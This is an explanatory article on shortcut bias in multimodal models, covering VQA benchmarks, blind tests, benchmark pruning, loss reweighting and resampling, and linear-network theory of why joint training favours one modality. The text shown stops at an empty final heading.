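# Shortcut bias in multimodal models and its mitigation by reweighting training examples

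## Multimodal models, shortcuts and example weights

A multimodal model is a machine-learning model that takes more than one kind of input, or modality, such as images, text and sound. The most common type is the vision-language model, which takes images and text together and usually answers in text. A standard test for these models is visual question answering (VQA), in which the model answers a written question about an image, such as "What color is the banana?"

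A multimodal model can do well in ordinary training without using all of its inputs. If most bananas in the training data are yellow, the question alone is enough to answer most questions about banana color, so a model can score well with little or no use of the image. Such a pattern is called a shortcut, and a trained model's reliance on shortcuts is called shortcut bias. One way to reduce this bias is reweighting, which changes how much each example counts during training but leaves the examples themselves unchanged. Reweighting works on some shortcuts and fails on others, partly because of how engineers build and train these models.

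### How image and text become an answer

VQA models of the late 2010s mostly had four parts, which Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019), in *RUBi*, write as one formula:

f(v, q) = c( m( e_v(v), e_q(q) ) )

The image encoder e_v is a network that turns the image v into a set of vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the image's contents. The question encoder e_q does the same for the words of the question q. A fusion step m combines the two sets of vectors, and a classifier c turns the result into a score for every answer on a fixed list. The model outputs the answer with the highest score.

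Current models write free text instead of choosing from a list. *LRCP* (2026), a paper on running these models more efficiently, reports that most of them connect a vision encoder, a projector and a language model in sequence. The projector converts the encoder's vectors into visual tokens, which have the same form as the tokens that represent pieces of text. The language model processes the visual and text tokens as one sequence and writes its response one token at a time, with each token depending on the image, the text and the tokens already written.

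*Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "fusion boundary" for the first layer in which image and text tokens can interact. Some recent models have no encoder before that boundary and feed image patches almost directly into the language model, though in the paper's comparison these models did worse on VQA for the same total computation. Wherever the boundary lies, a shared part of the network receives both inputs and produces the answer, and the architecture doesn't prevent it from relying on only one of them.

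### Training on an average

Training needs a measure of error. A loss function ℓ compares the model's output with the right answer and returns a number, which is larger the worse the output. The usual procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the average of this number over the training set as small as possible:

L = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of examples, xᵢ is the input of example i (in VQA, an image and a question) and yᵢ is its right answer. Statisticians call this empirical risk minimisation. In VQA the loss is normally cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the right answer. The loss is 0 when that probability is 1, about 0.69 when it is 0.5, and about 2.30 when it is 0.1.

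The average error does not measure how the model arrived at an answer, so a correct guess from the question lowers it as much as a correct reading of the image. It also counts every example equally, so a rule that works for nine cases in ten achieves most of the possible reduction. There is still a good reason to use it. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) explains that the average error of a fixed model on a sample is an unbiased estimate of its error on new data, but only if the new data come from the same distribution as the sample.

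### What makes a pattern a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on in-distribution tests but fail on out-of-distribution tests. Researchers usually create an in-distribution test by splitting their data at random into a training set and a test set, so that both follow the same distribution. An out-of-distribution test uses data that differ systematically from the training data.

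In their toy example, which has no text, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than random guessing once the shapes could appear elsewhere, because it had learned the location. Shape, location and the number of white pixels all fitted the training pictures equally well, so the network could not infer from the data that people intended it to use shape.

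The best-known out-of-distribution test for VQA is VQA-CP ("changing priors"), which *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) introduced. It divides existing VQA data so that each type of question has different common answers in training and in testing. For "how many" questions, the most frequent answer is 2 in the training set and 1 in the test set. *On Modality Bias Recognition and Reduction* (Guo, Nie and colleagues, 2022) reports that LXMERT, a strong model of its time, had an accuracy of 73.1% on the ordinary validation set and 51.8% on VQA-CP. The gap is large, but it is only a rough measure of shortcut bias because each benchmark has its own training split. The drop was larger for a simple network on coloured handwritten digits, which went from 99.2% to 55.6% when the test digits had different colours from the training digits.

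Shortcuts in multimodal data differ in which inputs they use. A unimodal shortcut uses only one modality, most often the text. In *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021) searched a large VQA training set for simple rules that predict the answer. They found that, of 95 questions containing "what", "color", "is" and "snow", about 91% had the answer "white". The rule fails on a question about the colour of a pink snow suit.

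A multimodal shortcut combines superficial cues from two modalities. In the same data, the correct answer was "tennis" in 98% of 667 cases where the question contained the words "what" and "sport" and the image contained a racket. In one exception, the question asks which sport the field in the background is for, and the correct answer is soccer despite the racket. A model that follows this rule does use the image, but badly, because it detects an object and ignores what the question asks about.

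A model takes a cross-modal shortcut when it answers a question about one modality using information from another. Ma and Lin (2026), in *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, studied models that take sound, images and text as input. In their example, a model is asked about the sound of a clip that shows a cello while a trumpet plays, and it describes a cello. To measure how common this is, they swapped pictures and soundtracks between pairs of clips. In both model families they tested, changing the picture affected the answer to a question about sound roughly as much as changing the sound did.

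The literature also uses the wider term "modality bias". *MLLMs are Deeply Affected by Modality Bias* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) applies it to any case where some modalities dominate learning and others contribute little. Modality bias and shortcut bias overlap but are not the same. The snow rule produces modality bias, while the racket rule is a shortcut to which both modalities contribute.

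### When a text cue is legitimate evidence

A multimodal model's use of text is sometimes legitimate. *UniMod* (2026), a paper on medical diagnosis, considers a model that receives a photograph of the back of the eye along with the clinical notes. If the notes contain the words "suspected glaucoma", the model can learn to rely on them and neglect the signs of disease in the photograph. But a doctor with the same file would read the notes too, and if the task is to reach a diagnosis from the whole file, the phrase is evidence. It becomes a shortcut if the purpose is to read the photograph, or if the model fails on patients whose notes are vague or missing.

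A single question can contain both useful and misleading cues. *Counterfactual VQA* (Niu, Tang and colleagues, 2020) separates "good" language context from "bad" language bias. The words "what color" correctly indicate that the answer is a colour, but the link from "bananas" to "yellow" misleads the model when the banana is green. A method that suppresses all influence of the question removes the useful context along with the bias.

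For benchmarks, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, define a non-visual shortcut as any pattern that makes the image redundant in a task meant to measure visual understanding. For example, a model can answer "How tall is the refrigerator?" from sound general knowledge of refrigerators' usual dimensions, which is a flaw in a test of vision. Brown, Yang and colleagues leave the designer to decide whether to rewrite such a question, vary the answers or accept the bias. A text cue therefore counts as a shortcut if the task requires the image or if the cue fails on other data. Someone has to decide what the task requires before correcting the bias, by reweighting or any other method.

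### Weighted loss

Reweighting multiplies the loss of each example by a number wᵢ, which is zero or more:

L_w = Σᵢ wᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) / Σᵢ wᵢ

If all the weights are equal, the weighted average is the ordinary average. An example with weight 9 counts as much as nine examples with weight 1. The methods differ mainly in where the weights come from. They may come from known groups in the data, a second model that is given only the question, or a measurement of how much the image contributes.

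Suppose a training set has 100 examples, each pairing a different picture with the question "What color is the banana?" The answer is "yellow" in 90 of them and "green" in 10, so a model that always answers "yellow" is right 90% of the time. If each green example gets a weight of 9 and each yellow one a weight of 1, both groups have a total weight of 90, and the same model's weighted accuracy is 50%.

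| Rule | Score with equal weights | Score with weight 9 on each green example |
|---|---|---|
| Always "yellow" | 90% | 50% |
| Always "green" | 10% | 50% |
| Correct colour from the image | 100% | 100% |

The loss changes in the same way. A model without access to the image must give "yellow" the same probability in all 100 cases, because the words are identical. With equal weights, its best choice is 0.9, and the average cross-entropy is about 0.33. With the new weights, its best choice is 0.5, and the loss is about 0.69. A model that reads the colour correctly and with confidence has a loss close to zero in both cases. The new weights therefore roughly double how much a model can reduce its loss by using the image.

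The weights remove the reward for guessing, but they do not by themselves make the model use the image, since they carry no information about where the banana is or how green differs from yellow. If the image encoder fails to register colour, the model can do no better than chance on the weighted data, and it will then do worse than before on ordinary bananas. The weights also do not distinguish good uses of the image from bad ones. Suppose that all ten green bananas are still on the tree. A model that says "green" whenever it detects leaves would get a perfect weighted score, but it would only have replaced a shortcut in the text with one in the image.

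### Resampling, new data and attention weights

Resampling changes how often training uses an example without changing its loss. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) presents resampling and weighting as two uses of the same statistical idea. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) describes a version of resampling that discards examples until the groups are equal in size. For the bananas, it would keep 10 yellow examples and discard 80. Another version draws each green example nine times as often as each yellow one.

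Drawing an example nine times as often has the same effect on average as giving it nine times the weight, but the two can behave differently in practice because training proceeds in small steps, each computed from a few randomly chosen examples. An, Ying and Zhu (2020) compared them in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*. Under reweighting, a green banana turns up rarely but causes a very large step when it does, so the steps vary more. They built a one-parameter problem in which two groups supply 90% and 10% of the data but should count for 40% and 60%. Reweighted training that began next to the best solution jumped to a worse one after a few steps, while resampled training stayed where it was. Real networks have vastly more parameters, and the instability depends on the step size, but resampling also did better in their classification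 and regression experiments.

The word "reweighting" also has an unrelated use, for changes to a language model's attention weights, which set how much each token draws on every other token. In *Attention to details, logits to truth*, Wang, Li and Liu (2026) change these weights while a trained model generates text, so that it draws more on the parts of the image that match the text. The method involves no training, so it does not weight training examples. Combined with a change in how the model selects its output, it cut the share of one small model's image descriptions that mention a nonexistent object from 29.4% to 17.8%.

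Adding or editing data goes further than weighting or resampling because it gives the model new examples to learn from. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) recommends generating new examples for a rare group when the groups are very unequal, since reweighting would then put very large weights on a few examples and make training unstable. Ma and Lin edit existing examples to repair the cross-modal shortcut. They take two clips that share a question about sound but have different answers, form all four combinations of picture and soundtrack, and label each by its soundtrack. Across the four, the picture no longer predicts the answer. In two of the combinations, the picture and sound disagree. Natural recordings rarely contain such mismatches, and reweighting cannot add them to a training set that has none.

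## Where shortcuts come from in the data, and how blind tests find them

Engineers can reweight training examples to counter a shortcut only after they or a separate model have found it. The simplest way to look for one is a blind test, which removes the image and counts how many questions a model still answers correctly. Researchers in visual question answering (VQA) have run such tests since the field's first large dataset, and many of the shortcuts they found came from the way people had written the questions.

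### Skewed answers in human-written questions

The original VQA dataset has about 614,000 questions on 204,000 images. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that "tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many".

Some of this skew reflects the world, since most bananas are yellow, and some comes from the question writers, who could see the image as they wrote. People rarely ask about things that are absent, so "Is there a clock tower in the picture?" is usually asked about pictures that contain one. For questions beginning "Do you see a", always answering "yes" is correct 87% of the time.

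The answers to each question need to vary, so making "yes" and "no" equally common across the whole dataset would not solve the problem. In the original data, the answer is "yes" for 98% of questions beginning "Is there a clock" and "no" for 69% of those beginning "Is the man standing". These biases can offset each other in the overall count while a text-only model still learns both. The spread of P(A | Q), the probability of an answer given the question, therefore matters more than the spread of P(A), the answer's overall probability.

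### Paired images in VQA v2

Goyal and colleagues built a second version of the dataset, VQA v2, on this principle. For each question, they showed a worker 24 images similar to the original and asked the worker to choose one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new image. A model that sees only the question must give the same answer to both images, so it gets at least one wrong.

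The balancing was incomplete. For 22% of the questions, workers found no suitable image among the 24. Sometimes the object was too small to appear in similar pictures, and sometimes other answers were too rare, as with "What color is the banana?", where the new answer could not be yellow. The method tended to fail on questions where one answer was most dominant. In about 9% of the questions, the most common answer for the new image was the same as for the old one.

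A question-only model scored 48.2% when trained and tested on the original data and 43.0% on the balanced data. On the standard VQA v2 test set it scored 44.3%, compared with 26.0% for always answering "yes" and 62.3% for the best model with images. Even perfect pairing would not bring the question-only score close to zero, because one answer can be right for one image in each pair. On yes/no questions, the question-only model scored 67.0%, well above the 50% that perfect balance would allow.

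The pairs also show whether a model's answer changes when the image does. One model with access to the images gave the same answer to both images in 59.9% of pairs after training on the original data, and in 49.4% after training on the balanced data. Balancing therefore made the model more responsive to the image, but the share of pairs with two correct answers rose only from 13.5% to 17.7%.

### Templates, generated text and prior knowledge

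Many newer benchmarks generate their questions from templates, which creates its own regularities. VSI-Bench, for example, asks spatial questions about videos of indoor scenes. Brown and colleagues, in their paper on "training on the test set", found that more than half of its counting questions have the answer "2". CV-Bench also uses templates, and some of its questions ask which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books are closer in 60 of the 64 questions that include them, while a bookcase is closer in none of the 42 that include one. A text-only model can therefore learn to pick the books without estimating distance.

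Questions from another VSI-Bench template are about the longest dimension of an object in centimetres. The dishwashers in the data average 90.4 cm with a standard deviation of only 3.4 cm, so the average is nearly always a good answer. But ceiling lights average 71.8 cm with a standard deviation of 55.8 cm, so a model needs visual input to estimate their size well. Brown and colleagues fitted a random forest, a simple model made of many decision trees, to these questions without any visual input. It scored 61.4%, compared with 29.9% for a baseline that uses the most frequent answers, and it relied almost entirely on the average size of each type of object.

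Text written by language models may contain cues that are harder to identify. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small text-only model on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it outscored all the multimodal models tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. They suggest that such results are possible because language models used to generate benchmark questions introduce hidden biases. Their experiment does not separate this cause from other possible causes, such as some findings being much more common than the rest.

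A model may also answer correctly from what it learned in pretraining. This may be general knowledge of the subject or the test itself, since public benchmarks end up in the web text that developers collect. Asadi and colleagues found that naming the benchmark in the prompt raised the blind accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on two medical and biological benchmarks, which is consistent with the model having learned something about those datasets.

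Zheng and colleagues tested the open model Qwen2.5-VL on MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions whose designers had already removed those that text-only models could answer. When they replaced each image with a plain white one, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 34.9% and the 32-billion-parameter version scored 40.2%, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options. Black images and random noise gave almost the same results. Larger language models usually know more, so the larger version's higher score is consistent with the models answering from prior knowledge.

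### Separating knowledge from learnable patterns

Brown and colleagues call shortcuts that depend on what a language model learned in pretraining knowledge-based. Statistical shortcuts depend on regularities in a benchmark's own questions and answers, such as the frequent "2" in VSI-Bench. An ordinary blind test measures what a model can already answer, so it can miss a statistical shortcut that the model has not yet had a chance to learn. Their Test-set Stress-Test gives a text-only model that chance:

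1. Split the test questions at random into five parts.
2. Fine-tune a text-only language model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions, answer options and correct answers in four of the parts.
3. Score the model on the fifth part. For a multiple-choice question, the score is the probability it gives to the correct option. For a numerical question, the score depends on how close its answer is.
4. Repeat this with each of the other parts left out in turn, so that every question has a score from a model that did not train on it.

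Each question's score, s(x), estimates how easy the question is to answer without the image. The benchmark's score is the average over all questions. Subtracting the same model's score before fine-tuning from this average shows how much the model learned from patterns in the test set. The procedure takes about 36 minutes on one modern graphics processor for the 5,130 questions of VSI-Bench.

The table gives results for five benchmarks. VideoMME contains questions about videos, MMMU is the university-level benchmark that MMMU-Pro is based on, and MMStar is a control because its designers selected questions that need the image.

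| Benchmark | Text-only score before fine-tuning | Score after fine-tuning on other test questions | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

(The gains come from unrounded scores.)

The model learned a lot from the two template-based benchmarks and almost nothing from MMMU. Yet GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the images. It probably relied on knowledge, because the test questions contain few patterns for a text-only model to learn. An ordinary blind test, which involves no fine-tuning, can miss such patterns. Before fine-tuning, the model that was later fine-tuned scored about the same on MMStar (24.2) as on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench (25.5), but fine-tuning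 added 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench.

These figures depend somewhat on the scoring method. If the test counts correct answers instead of averaging probabilities, the gain on MMMU is 5.4 points, and the gain on CV-Bench ranged from about 13 to 18 points across repeated tests. The random split could also exaggerate the gain on VSI-Bench, because questions about the same scene can land in different parts, but keeping them together lowered the gain only from 17.9 to 17.0 points. A small gain does not rule out shortcuts, since a stronger text-only model might find patterns that this one missed.

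The same patterns affect ordinary training. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B, an open video model, on 10,000 new questions that used VSI-Bench's templates but different scenes. Its score on VSI-Bench rose by 20.4 points with the video, from 36.7 to 57.1, and by 18.8 points without it, from 25.9 to 44.7. Training had therefore taught the model patterns that helped nearly as much without the video. Without the blind test, its developers would have seen only a large gain in accuracy.

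### Removing the most predictable questions

Once each question has a score, a benchmark designer can remove the easiest to guess, which amounts to giving them a weight of zero in the test. Iterative Bias Pruning removes a batch of questions with the highest s(x), reruns the diagnosis on the rest, and continues until it reaches a set limit or no question scores above a threshold. It has to repeat the diagnosis because removing questions changes the patterns in the rest. For instance, if many counting questions with the answer "2" are removed, "3" may become the best guess.

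Removing any set of questions can change a benchmark's scores, so Brown and colleagues compared each filtering method with removing the same number of questions at random. They measured the gap between a model's score with vision and its blind score. They made their main example, VSI-Bench-Debiased, by removing 54% of VSI-Bench with hand-written filters for each question type. For the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B, the blind score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 and the score with vision fell from 57.1 to 48.7. The gap therefore grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points, while random removal left it at 12.4.

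The automatic method did less well. When it removed the same share of questions within each type, the gap was between 14.1 and 14.7 points, still more than the 12.2 to 12.4 points under random removal. A simpler version, which only separated multiple-choice from numerical questions, removed 19.5% of the benchmark without changing the gap. On MMMU, removing 100 questions changed another model's gap from 6.7 to 7.5 points, well within the range that random removal produced. This makes sense if blind success on MMMU comes mostly from knowledge, although the same model's gap hardly changed on VSI-Bench-Debiased either.

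Pruning also has drawbacks. The hand-written filters removed 85.7% of one type of question about directions but only 2.3% of an easier type, so the new benchmark measures a different mix of skills. Which questions are removed also depends on the diagnostic model. Of the 1,132 VSI-Bench questions removed by the language model, the random forest or both, only 68 were flagged by both. The same problem can arise when a text-only model is used to set training weights, because a different text-only model may pick out different examples.

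### Blind scores of recent models

Models released since late 2025 can still answer many benchmark questions without images. Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six widely used benchmarks, three of them medical or biological. Without images, the models kept on average 70–80% of the accuracy they had with images.

That percentage includes lucky guesses. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) corrects for them with a measure called chance-corrected blind retention:

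ρ = (a_blind − c) / (a_image − c)

Here a_blind and a_image are the accuracies without and with the image, and c is the accuracy expected from guessing. In that paper's tests of a small model, two benchmarks had similar ratios before the correction, 0.83 and 0.85. After the correction, the ratios were 0.27 and 0.66, so the model's success depended much more on the image in the benchmark with the lower ratio.

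Correcting for guessing also lowers the ratio in Asadi and colleagues' results. GPT-5.1 answered 829 of the 1,730 questions in MMMU-Pro (47.9%) correctly without the images, and its accuracy with them was 76.0%, so the uncorrected ratio is 0.63. Guessing among four options gives 25%, which brings the corrected ratio to about 0.45. This is still high for a benchmark whose designers had tried to remove questions that can be answered without the images.

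Guessing also inflates counts that combine several models. B-Clean, a cleaning method from Asadi and colleagues, removes every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image. With three models, it removed about 75% of MMMU-Pro. But if three models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right on about 58% of the questions, so B-Clean discards many questions that contain no shortcut. Guessing may also inflate the figure in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), which reports that for 46.1% of 4,751 questions, at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, was right without the image. That figure could also be too low, because GPT-5.5 returned an empty reply to 78.9% of the blind questions.

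Even a benchmark built to require images can contain questions where the image makes no difference. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) ran three models on MMStar with and without images. On 303 of the 1,500 questions, the models' combined accuracy was the same in both conditions. This can mean that the text gives the answer away, or that the question was too hard for all three models even with the image.

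A wide range of models scored 49–60% without the image and 57–94% with it on 960 questions in *HumanVQA* (2026), a November study that compares models with people. By contrast, GPT-6 Astra, a flagship model from late 2026, rarely passed the blind test in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026). It attempted 522 visual reasoning tasks three times each with the images or videos removed, and passed 67 at least once but only 4 on all three attempts. Four is about what chance would produce on questions with two possible answers, by the paper's estimate.

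One task in that benchmark was to say what had probably created the muddy channel that rescue workers were clearing. GPT-6 Astra answered that a flood or mudflow had, and invented torn-away banks and uprooted trees as evidence. The question had already narrowed the possibilities, but the very low rate of repeated success suggests that the tasks contain few cues the model could use reliably. The model might still do better without images on older benchmarks, where more of the answers follow from the text or from public data.

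### Images that contradict expectations

A blind test can also show how a model answers without the image, so that researchers can check whether adding the image changes the answer. *Seeing is Believing* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ViSiP-Bench for this purpose. The benchmark has 4,500 pairs of images and multiple-choice questions about unusual but possible situations, such as a square watermelon. Some images are photographs and others come from image generators.

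Earlier benchmarks of this kind were designed as if all models would give the same answer without the image. Ma and colleagues found that agreement between models was below 80%, and that models could answer more than 15% of the items in existing benchmarks correctly without the image. Some successes were luck. Others came from wording that gave the answer away, such as asking what is "unusual" about the colour of a rose. In a few cases the unusual answer was the model's default, as with one small model that gave pink as the usual colour of dolphins.

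ViSiP-Bench therefore asks each model every question without the image first. It discards the questions that the model gets right and asks the rest again with the image. The share of these on which the model repeats its blind answer is its prior adherence rate:

PAR = (number of questions with the same wrong answer before and after the image) / (number of questions with a wrong blind answer)

Of the 24 models tested, GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate at 26.0%, followed by Gemini 3 Flash at 28.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was at 30.4%, and a very small open model had the highest rate at 72.1%. A rate of 26% over thousands of clear images suggests that expectations still interfere with what strong models report. However, repeating the blind answer does not prove that the text caused the mistake, since a model that misreads the image may choose the same option.

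Ma and colleagues conclude that larger models do not reliably resist their expectations better, and they point to certain categories of question where size did not help. Overall, though, the largest version had a much lower rate than the smallest in all six families of open models, for example 37.0% against 63.2% for Qwen2.5-VL. Asking Qwen3-VL-8B to reason step by step raised its rate from 42.7% to 47.7%.

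They also tried to weaken these expectations by finding a model's most confident ones and fine-tuning it on sentences about real exceptions. This lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's rate to 35.1% and left its MMMU-Pro score almost unchanged. Another method, which penalises answers that the model would also give for an empty image, lowered the rate to 32.1% but cut the MMMU-Pro score from 55.9% to 41.9%.

### Different questions about the same image

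Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, kept the images fixed and varied the questions. They took 540 images from 21 existing benchmarks, each with its original question, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions for each image. Gemini based three of these on the original question or on smaller questions about details. It wrote the fourth from the image alone, so that the original question could not influence the wording.

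All eleven models they tested did worst on this fourth version. With the image, accuracy ranged from 39.8% to 74.3% on the original questions and from 10.0% to 42.0% on the fourth version. The researchers also ran a blind test, without the image, on the six smaller open models, but not on the commercial ones because of the cost. The six models scored between 1% and 9% on every version, including the original questions.

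The low blind scores are good evidence that at least these six models need the image to answer the questions. They also make it unlikely that text shortcuts explain the large drop on the fourth version. Qwen3.5-9B's score with the image, for example, fell from 69.3% to 42.0%, while its blind score fell only from 8.7% to 3.9%. The new questions were probably just harder. They were hard even for Gemini, since human reviewers corrected 42.8% of the answers it wrote.

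The result also shows that a language model can write questions that do not leak their answers. One likely reason for the contrast with other benchmarks is that models had to write out an answer, which a second language model compared with the correct one. A list of options makes guessing easier and can itself contain cues.

Singla and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to improve a small model, Qwen3.5-4B. Their method, GRPO, samples several answers to each question and makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. A correct answer earned a reward of 0.7, and following the required format earned another 0.3. They kept the image encoder fixed and trained a separate set of additional parameters for each version of the questions.

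On 100 held-out images, accuracy rose by 17.1 to 26.7 points, depending on the version. Some of this gain may come from better formatting. On 200 questions from other sources, which are a better test, accuracy rose from 40.9% to between 48.6% and 58.4%. The paper describes this as reduced reliance on text. That is plausible, especially as 40 of these questions came from a benchmark designed to detect such reliance, but higher accuracy with the image could also come from better reasoning about visual details the model could already detect.

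### What a blind test cannot show

A correct blind answer shows that the image was unnecessary for that answer, but not that the model ignores the image when it has one. If a model says that a banana is yellow both with and without the picture, it may have guessed both times, or it may have used the picture when it had it. *Mirage Probes* (2026) makes the same point about its own labels. It explains that we can't tell from the output alone whether the model ignored the image, so comparing the answer with the blind answer is only an indirect measure. Asadi and colleagues also do not claim that models never use images.

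A model's explanation that mentions details of a picture is weak evidence that the model used the picture. When Asadi and colleagues asked models about images without supplying them, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. When asked for the number on a licence plate in a missing image, Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas number.

Blind scores also depend on the prompt. GPT-5.1 scored lower on three benchmarks when the prompt said the image was missing and asked for a best guess than when it did not mention the missing image. Asadi and colleagues take this as a sign that the model uses more hidden cues when it behaves as if an image were present. Greater caution after the warning could also explain part of the drop. Either way, a test that asks the model to guess may find fewer shortcuts than one that removes the image without saying so.

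A low blind score can also be misleading. Without the images, GPT-5.5 correctly answered only 39 of the 4,500 questions in ViSiP-Bench, where random guessing would get about 1,125 right. The text strongly influenced the model's answers, but led it to the wrong ones. Only the second round, which included the images, showed how often the model kept those wrong answers.

Changing the image while keeping the question fixed, as in the VQA v2 pairs, gives more direct evidence of whether a model uses the image. If the correct answer changes and the model's answer stays the same, the model did not detect or did not use the difference. If its answer changes, the image had some influence, but possibly through a superficial cue such as a tennis racket. A blind test cannot detect that kind of shortcut because it removes the whole image.

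## Why joint training favours one modality

A model trained on both images and text can end up relying on one of them, partly because networks learn from their inputs at different speeds. Whatever a network learns first reduces its error, and only the remaining error drives further learning. A blind test can show that the text of a question predicts its answer, but that alone does not explain the reliance, because in most training data the image also predicts the answer, often more reliably.

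Zhang, Latham and Saxe (2024), in *Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks*, calculated these speeds for networks simple enough to analyse mathematically. A deep linear network multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another, so it can only compute weighted sums of its inputs, however many layers it has. This is far too limited for VQA. But because the layers multiply one another, the network's learning is nonlinear, with delays and sudden improvements like those of larger networks.

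### Early and late fusion

With two modalities, x_A and x_B, the network's output is

ŷ = W_A x_A + W_B x_B

Here W_A is the product of all the matrices between modality A and the output, and W_B is the corresponding product for B. Training starts from small random weights and uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights a little in the direction that most reduces the average squared difference between ŷ and the correct value y.

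Networks differ in where they combine the modalities. In early fusion, the network combines the two inputs in the first layer, and they share all later layers. In late fusion, each input has its own layers, and the network adds the two results at the end. Intermediate fusion is anything in between.

The simplest late-fusion network has two layers and takes a single number from each modality. The total weight of A is W_A = v_A u_A, where u_A is its first-layer weight and v_A its second-layer weight. The gradient of each weight is proportional to the other, so both change slowly while they are close to zero. At this stage they grow exponentially, at a rate set by the covariance between A and the target. B's weights grow in the same way at their own rate. If A's rate is modestly higher, the gap soon becomes large, and the network can finish learning A while B's weights are still tiny.

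The network is then near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the error is not at its minimum. At this saddle, W_A gives the best prediction that A alone allows and W_B is zero. A second saddle has the roles reversed. The training error stays almost flat until B's weights have grown enough to affect the output.

Early-fusion linear networks have no such saddles. Both modalities use the same later layers, so once those layers have grown, they carry the signal from B as well as from A. The network learns both at almost the same time.

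### How long the one-modality phase lasts

Let t_A and t_B be the times at which the total weights of A and B get halfway to the level where they first settle, with A the faster. For a two-layer late-fusion network, Zhang and colleagues derived

t_B / t_A = 1 + (‖Σ_yA‖ − ‖Σ_yB‖) / ‖Σ_yB − Σ_yA Σ_A⁻¹ Σ_AB‖

Σ_yA and Σ_yB contain the covariances of the target with each modality, Σ_A those within A, and Σ_AB those between A and B. ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. If the modalities are uncorrelated, Σ_AB is zero and the ratio is ‖Σ_yA‖ / ‖Σ_yB‖.

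The denominator on the right measures how strongly B is still related to the error after the network has fitted A. If the modalities are correlated, A already predicts part of what B would contribute, so less error remains for B to reduce and B's weights grow more slowly. If one modality duplicates the other, the denominator is zero and the network never learns B. VQA data have some of this redundancy. When most bananas in the data are yellow, a question about a banana's colour and the picture usually suggest the same answer.

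Later fusion also lengthens the phase in networks with more than two layers. The weights in the layers after the fusion point grow while the network learns A, which then speeds up learning B. Later fusion leaves fewer of these layers. Zhang and colleagues tested this in five-layer nonlinear networks. The input was two pictures of handwritten digits. Noise could corrupt one of them, and the networks learned faster from the picture corrupted less often. The table shows how much longer they took to reach 50% accuracy from the other picture alone, as a ratio averaged over five runs.

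| Layer where the modalities meet | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (early fusion) | 1.30 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 1.53 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 1.90 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 3.38 | 1.32 |
| 5 (late fusion) | 6.38 | 2.53 |

The fully connected networks followed the predicted trend throughout. In the convolutional networks, which are designed for images, the fusion point made little difference until the last two layers.

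### A worked case

A network may learn the less useful modality first. Suppose the target is y = x_A + 3x_B, where the inputs x_A and x_B are uncorrelated scalars.

| | Modality A | Modality B |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 1 | 3 |
| Variance | 4 | 1 |
| Covariance with the target (coefficient × variance) | 4 | 3 |
| Target variance explained (coefficient² × variance) | 4 | 9 |

A late-fusion network learns A first, with a time ratio of 4/3, because A has the larger covariance with the target. But learning A leaves 9 of the target's total variance of 13 unexplained, while learning B first would leave only 4. Zhang and colleagues call this "superficial modality preference". *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) describes another toy task with the same outcome.

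The order in which the network learns A and B depends partly on the scale of the inputs. Dividing every value of A by two lowers its variance to 1 and raises its coefficient to 2. A contains the same information and still explains 4 units of the target's variance, but its covariance with the target is now 2, so the network learns B first.

Correlation between the original inputs lengthens the delay. At a correlation of 0.5, the covariances with the target become 7 and 4, and the time ratio rises from 1.33 to 2.33. At 0.9, the ratio is about 9. The network also temporarily overweights A. At a correlation of 0.5, A's weight first settles at 1.75 and falls to its correct value of 1 only when the network learns B.

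In this theory, weighting the loss turns each covariance into a weighted average over the examples. Giving more weight to examples where A is misleading lowers A's covariance with the target. If it falls below B's, the network learns B first. This is a reason to expect reweighting to work, at least in networks that cannot fit every training example.

### How a temporary phase becomes permanent

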